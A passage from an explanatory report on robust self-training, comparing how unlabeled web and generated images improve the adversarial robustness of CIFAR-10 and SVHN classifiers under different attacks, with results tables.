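On SVHN, the unlabeled images came from a dataset that people had already collected and labeled, so they were cleaner than real unlabeled data. For CIFAR-10, both groups took unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures returned by web searches for about 75,000 words. CIFAR-10 is a hand-picked subset of this collection.

Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 categories and an eleventh category for everything else. They removed near-copies of test images and took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten categories. They estimate that 90% to 95% of the selected images are relevant, although many of those selected as frogs or deer show something else. Uesato and colleagues first kept only images whose search word matched a category, then ranked them by a classifier's confidence.

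The source of the images mattered more than the labels. Adding 32,000 web images to 4,000 labeled images raised robust accuracy to 48.6%, compared with 54.1% for the same number of unlabeled CIFAR-10 images. Switching to web images lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while hiding the labels of the CIFAR-10 images had lowered it by 1.4. The web images still provided 70% as much gain as labeled CIFAR-10 images.

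To measure the effect of relevance, Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their 500,000 images with random ones from the same collection. With 80% relevant images, the results were close to those with the full selection, and 50% still gave a noticeable gain. When all the images were random, they neither helped nor hurt adversarial training, but they made the noise-trained version worse than using no unlabeled images.

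These results roughly agree with the Gaussian model's 1/α² rule, under which 500,000 images, half of them relevant, are worth 125,000 relevant ones. In a separate experiment, Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000, so the rule predicts slightly more than half the full gain for the half-relevant set.

The benefit of each additional image falls quickly. Ghosh and colleagues found that a random fifth of the web images gave about half the gain on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, all 531,000 extra images added 7.0 points, while a random 1% of them added 2.0 and a random 10% added 4.7. Choosing the 10% by clustering instead raised the gain to 6.9 points.

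A network in the first table can therefore miss only a small share of the gain and still need many more images to make up the difference. On CIFAR-10, a fivefold increase in images provided half the gain, so making up a 6% shortfall would take about 20% more images. By this rough estimate, which combines different experiments, a pseudo-labeled CIFAR-10 image was worth about 0.8 of a labeled one.

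In one experiment, using more web images did harm. Uesato and colleagues trained the same type of network with all the CIFAR-10 labels and different numbers of web images. MultiTargeted is the stronger of the two attacks in the table because it tries to push each image toward every wrong category in turn.

| Web images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted attack |
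|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 images to irrelevant images in the set. That set also contained duplicates, because some categories had too few matches. Before the confidence filter, about a million images matched search words for "dog", but only about 50,000 matched those for "deer" or "frog".

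Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) later found no comparable drop in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, where they selected images by classifier score alone. Robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. They took the final decline as a sign that the additional images were less relevant, but repeated runs of their baseline varied by about 0.25 points, so the decline may be chance. The large drop in the earlier experiment probably came from how Uesato and colleagues assembled their images, not from the number of images.

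Small changes in how unlabeled images are selected and used also matter. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.7 points by repeating Carmon and colleagues' selection with a different classifier, and about one point by filling 70% of each training batch with unlabeled images instead of half. Each labeled image still counted about four times as much as an unlabeled one, because there were ten times as many unlabeled images.

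**Altered copies.** Altering existing images improves robustness less than adding new ones. AutoAugment, a set of learned image transformations, raised the standard accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network from 96.0% to 97.4%, while standard self-training on the 500,000 web images reached only 96.4%. In adversarial training, however, AutoAugment left robust accuracy at about 47%, and Cutout, which hides part of each image, raised it to 51.2%. Robust self-training reached 62.5%. Part of this difference comes from overfitting, since stopping the supervised training early raised robust accuracy to 54.1%.

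### Stronger attacks

The measured benefit of unlabeled data can depend on the attack used for testing. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, 200,000 web images improved robust accuracy by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.8 points under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. Their best network reached 56.3% under the MultiTargeted attack, 3.7 points above TRADES, but it was about three times as deep as the TRADES network.

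Their training method may explain part of this. During training, they attacked the margin, which is the difference between the network's score for the target label and its highest score for any other label. Gowal and colleagues compared this with the more common attack on the logarithmic loss. When trained with web images, both networks had 61.5% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. Under a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy fell to 55.2% for the network trained against margin attacks and 58.4% for the other. Training against margin attacks seems to produce networks whose gradients mislead weak attacks, a problem known as gradient masking.

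Carmon and colleagues' method held up better. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.5% to 59.5%. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks with and without unlabeled images and tested them under strong attacks. The table shows their 2020 results.

| Training and test | Labeled images only | With unlabeled images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 |
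| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.5 |
| Best recipe, CIFAR-10 | 57.20% | 65.88% | 8.7 |
| Best recipe, CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 128/255 | 74.50% | 80.53% | 6.0 |
| Best recipe, CIFAR-100 | 30.03% | 36.88% | 6.9 |

The best training recipe uses TRADES with a much larger network and a different activation function, and averages the network's weights during training. On CIFAR-10, unlabeled images helped at least as much with this recipe as with the simpler ones.

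Better training can still help as much as additional data. Without additional images, the best recipe beat four earlier methods that had used them, including Uesato and colleagues' method. Comparing scores across papers therefore reveals little about what unlabeled images contribute, unless the papers use the same networks and training methods.

Ghosh and colleagues retested robust self-training on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the gain from unlabeled images shrank from 10.4 points under an ordinary gradient attack to 7.0 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it grew from 7.1 to 9.4 points. This larger gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, because their supervised network reached only 49.2% under AutoAttack, nearly three points below the one Gowal and colleagues trained with TRADES.

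Strong attacks thus confirm that unlabeled images help, but they give less evidence about how well those images replace labeled ones when labels are scarce. Uesato and colleagues ran their comparisons with 1,000 and 4,000 labels under the 20-step attack, and their method lost most of its advantage under a stronger attack.

### Where pseudo-labeled data stands in 2026

The scores from 2019 and 2020 have been surpassed, but adversarial training with pseudo-labeled images is still the state of the art. In a 2026 conference paper, Ghosh and colleagues report that the best method of this kind on RobustBench uses a few hundred million generated images. One of the top CIFAR-10 networks there used 300 million and has 73.7% robust accuracy.

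Computing time has replaced labeling as the main constraint. The image generator used by Ghosh and colleagues produces about 71 images per second on one A100, a processor for AI training. At that speed, generating 100 million images takes 16 days and 300 million takes seven weeks, before adversarial training begins.

The theorems on self-training assume fresh draws from the input distribution, so they fit generated images less well than web images. Yet in experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, a million images from a generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images helped almost as much as 500,000 web images. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making it harder for a network to memorize its training images. Carmon and colleagues noticed that robust accuracy declined late in training without unlabeled images but not with them.

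Reaching similar robustness may still take fewer real photographs than generated images. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 method that reached about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images. The 2020 study had reached 65.9% with 500,000 web images and a network of the same size.

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs in standard test collections. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a medical task, detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They used about 680 labeled X-rays and roughly 5,300 unlabeled ones from a different collection. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random tenth of the unlabeled X-rays, 56% with a tenth chosen by clustering and 58% with all of them. Both classes were equally common, so always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The test set contained only about 170 images, so the difference between 53% and 58% is eight or nine images.
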